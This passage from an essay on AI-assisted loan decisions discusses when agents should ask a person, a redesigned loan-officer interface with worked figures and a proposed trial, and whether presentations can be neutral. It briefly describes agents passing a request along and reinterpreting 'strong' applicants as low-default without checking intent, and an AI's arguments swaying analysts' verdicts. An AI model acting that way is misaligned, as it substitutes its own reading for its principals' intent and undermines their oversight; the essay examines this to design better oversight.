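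Tomašev and colleagues argue that fixed checkpoints suit stable conditions, while uncertain conditions need an agent that calls for a person when a problem comes up. They use "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations, to mean the range of instructions that someone follows without thinking. Following instructions this way becomes more dangerous when agents delegate to each other. A manager might ask for "strong" applicants, and an agent might pass the request to another agent, which treats "strong" as "unlikely to default". The agents can do this without breaking a rule or asking what the manager meant.

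Their proposed remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should question a permitted request, or ask a person to check it, when the context makes it ambiguous. They also suggest that tasks whose success depends on preference usually need a person to specify the values and give repeated feedback.

A simple rule shows how such friction could rise with stakes and uncertainty. Let *d* be the chance that the officer would make a different choice from the agent's, *c* the average cost per file of the wrong choice, *n* the number of files it affects and *t* the cost of an interruption. The agent should stop when

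*d* × *c* × *n* > *t*.

Suppose an interruption takes five minutes. If there is a 30% chance that the officer would prefer a different layout for one memo, and fixing it takes two minutes, asking would save an expected 0.6 minutes of work, so the agent should carry on. If there is only a 10% chance that the officer would disagree with a cut-off that applies to 400 files, but the wrong figure wastes an average of 12 minutes per file, asking would save an expected 480 minutes, so the agent should ask.

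The weak point is *d*, because an agent that treats 15% as the obvious figure will estimate almost no chance of disagreement and never ask. A bank should therefore list some choices that always need a person, including cut-offs and rules that exclude applicants. The list has to be short, or it will only lengthen the officer's queue of requests.

### The baker's loan, redesigned

An interface for the bakery loan could combine several of these ideas. Before seeing a score, the officer writes down which gains and losses should count and proposes a cut-off. This officer counts the bank's £6,000 gain and £24,000 loss, plus the £10,000 harm a default would do to the baker, and writes "15%". The software confirms that the figures imply 15%, and would flag the mismatch if the officer had written 20%. It also points out gaps in the officer's reasons, such as seasonal trade, and prompts the officer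 to consider a smaller loan.

The software then estimates an 18% chance of default on £40,000 and 14% on £25,000. It also gives the strongest argument it can for each of two rival weightings. The first counts only the bank's money, on the grounds that the baker can judge the risks to their own finances. The second also counts what the baker would gain from a successful shop, on the grounds that counting only the harm makes borrowing look worse than it is.

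Suppose success would be worth £8,000 to the baker, and a smaller loan reduces every gain and loss proportionally. The software recalculates the average value of each loan, counting refusal as zero.

| What counts | Cut-off | £40,000 loan | £25,000 loan | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's money and the harm to the baker (the officer's choice) | 15% | −£1,200 | £250 | £25,000 |
| Only the bank's money | 20% | £600 | £1,125 | £25,000 |
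| The bank's money, the harm to the baker and the baker's gain | 29% | £5,360 | £4,550 | £40,000 |

The officer would have refused the £40,000 loan if it had been the only one on offer. Once the smaller loan is an option, refusing is not the best choice under any of the three weightings. The officer now has to decide whether the baker's gains count for enough to justify lending the full amount. If the harm counts in full, the larger loan is better only when each pound the baker gains counts for at least 64p.

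The software can also show which estimates could change the best choice. By the officer's own weighting, the smaller loan is only £250 better than refusal. If a default on it would cost the baker more than about £8,000, instead of the assumed £6,250, refusal becomes the best choice again. The officer might ask the baker about savings before deciding. The officer then chooses and records a reason, and can still change the weights.

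Few of these steps have been tested in this form:

| Step | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The officer sets weights first | Ma and colleagues' sliders | Tested as part of a larger design |
| The software comments on the officer's reasons | Reicherts and colleagues' investment plans | Tried with 21 people |
| The software argues for rival weightings | Short critiques of criteria in a shortlisting study | Proposed in this form |
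| The software recalculates the result under each | Ma and colleagues' sliders updated the total | Proposed in this form |

An officer with four hundred files a day could not do this for each one. But if 6% of applicants fall between cut-offs of 15% and 20%, those two weightings lead to different decisions on only 24 files, which would take two hours at five minutes each. The software could select these files without relying on its confidence, although it would miss a file if its estimate of the risk were badly wrong.

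A bank could test the whole design by randomly giving officers software that suggests a cut-off of 15% or 20%, and randomly giving half of each group the new interface. If the suggested cut-off changes the approval rate by 30 percentage points with the old interface and 10 with the new one, the new interface has made officers much less dependent on the software's figure. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 740 officers if each judged one file, which may help explain why most studies have tested something easier. The officers must also be free to use their own weights, or their oversight will still be nominal.

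### Whether a presentation can be neutral

A sceptic could say that the redesign only moves the influence, since somebody still chose which two rival weightings to show, wrote the arguments and put one above the other. Language models may also leave out unusual views. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on using AI in public debate, notes that the summaries these models write often underrepresent minority viewpoints. If few people in the training data think a lender should count the effect on a borrower's family, that weighting may never appear.

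The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly defends nudges by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some form, so it is pointless to wish nudges away. Koralus replies that many equivalent ways of presenting a choice lead to much the same results. He also distinguishes arrangements that nobody designed, such as the layouts of some old cities, from those that somebody built to steer people.

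Anthropic's trial with analysts suggests that Koralus's reply works better for the wording of a form than for an AI that argues a case. But Sunstein's point doesn't show that all presentations are equally bad. A bank can randomize the order of the weightings, so that the order doesn't always disadvantage the same group of applicants, and measure how much the order changes the verdicts. A lean of 5 points is a smaller problem than the 72 points in Anthropic's trial. These measurements won't reveal a weighting that everyone has left out, so the bank also needs suggestions from people outside the system, including borrowers.

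### People who ask the AI for their criteria

An officer given an empty box marked "your criteria" can paste the question into a chatbot, and many probably would. People in Marcoccia's film quizzes usually asked for the AI's answer, and some investors in Reicherts and colleagues' study found it annoying or hard to type out their reasons.

Koralus argues that people partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an AI that helps with many decisions could gradually shape the criteria they use, including those for deciding when to use AI. A loan officer who has always asked a chatbot what matters in a loan may have few criteria of their own to write in the box.

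Asking about real cases might help, because people often find it easier to judge a case than to state a principle. The software could show two past applicants, one with a safer business and one who would gain more from the loan, and ask which the officer would rather fund. After several choices, it could show the weighting they imply and ask whether the officer agrees with it. A determined officer could paste the cases into a chatbot too.

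No interface can prevent that, but it isn't necessarily a disaster, because the recalculation gives the officer a reason to examine the criteria wherever they came from. An officer who pasted in "15%" would still see that the full loan is worth making at 20%. If the officer doesn't care which figure the bank uses, the bank should give the choice to someone who does.
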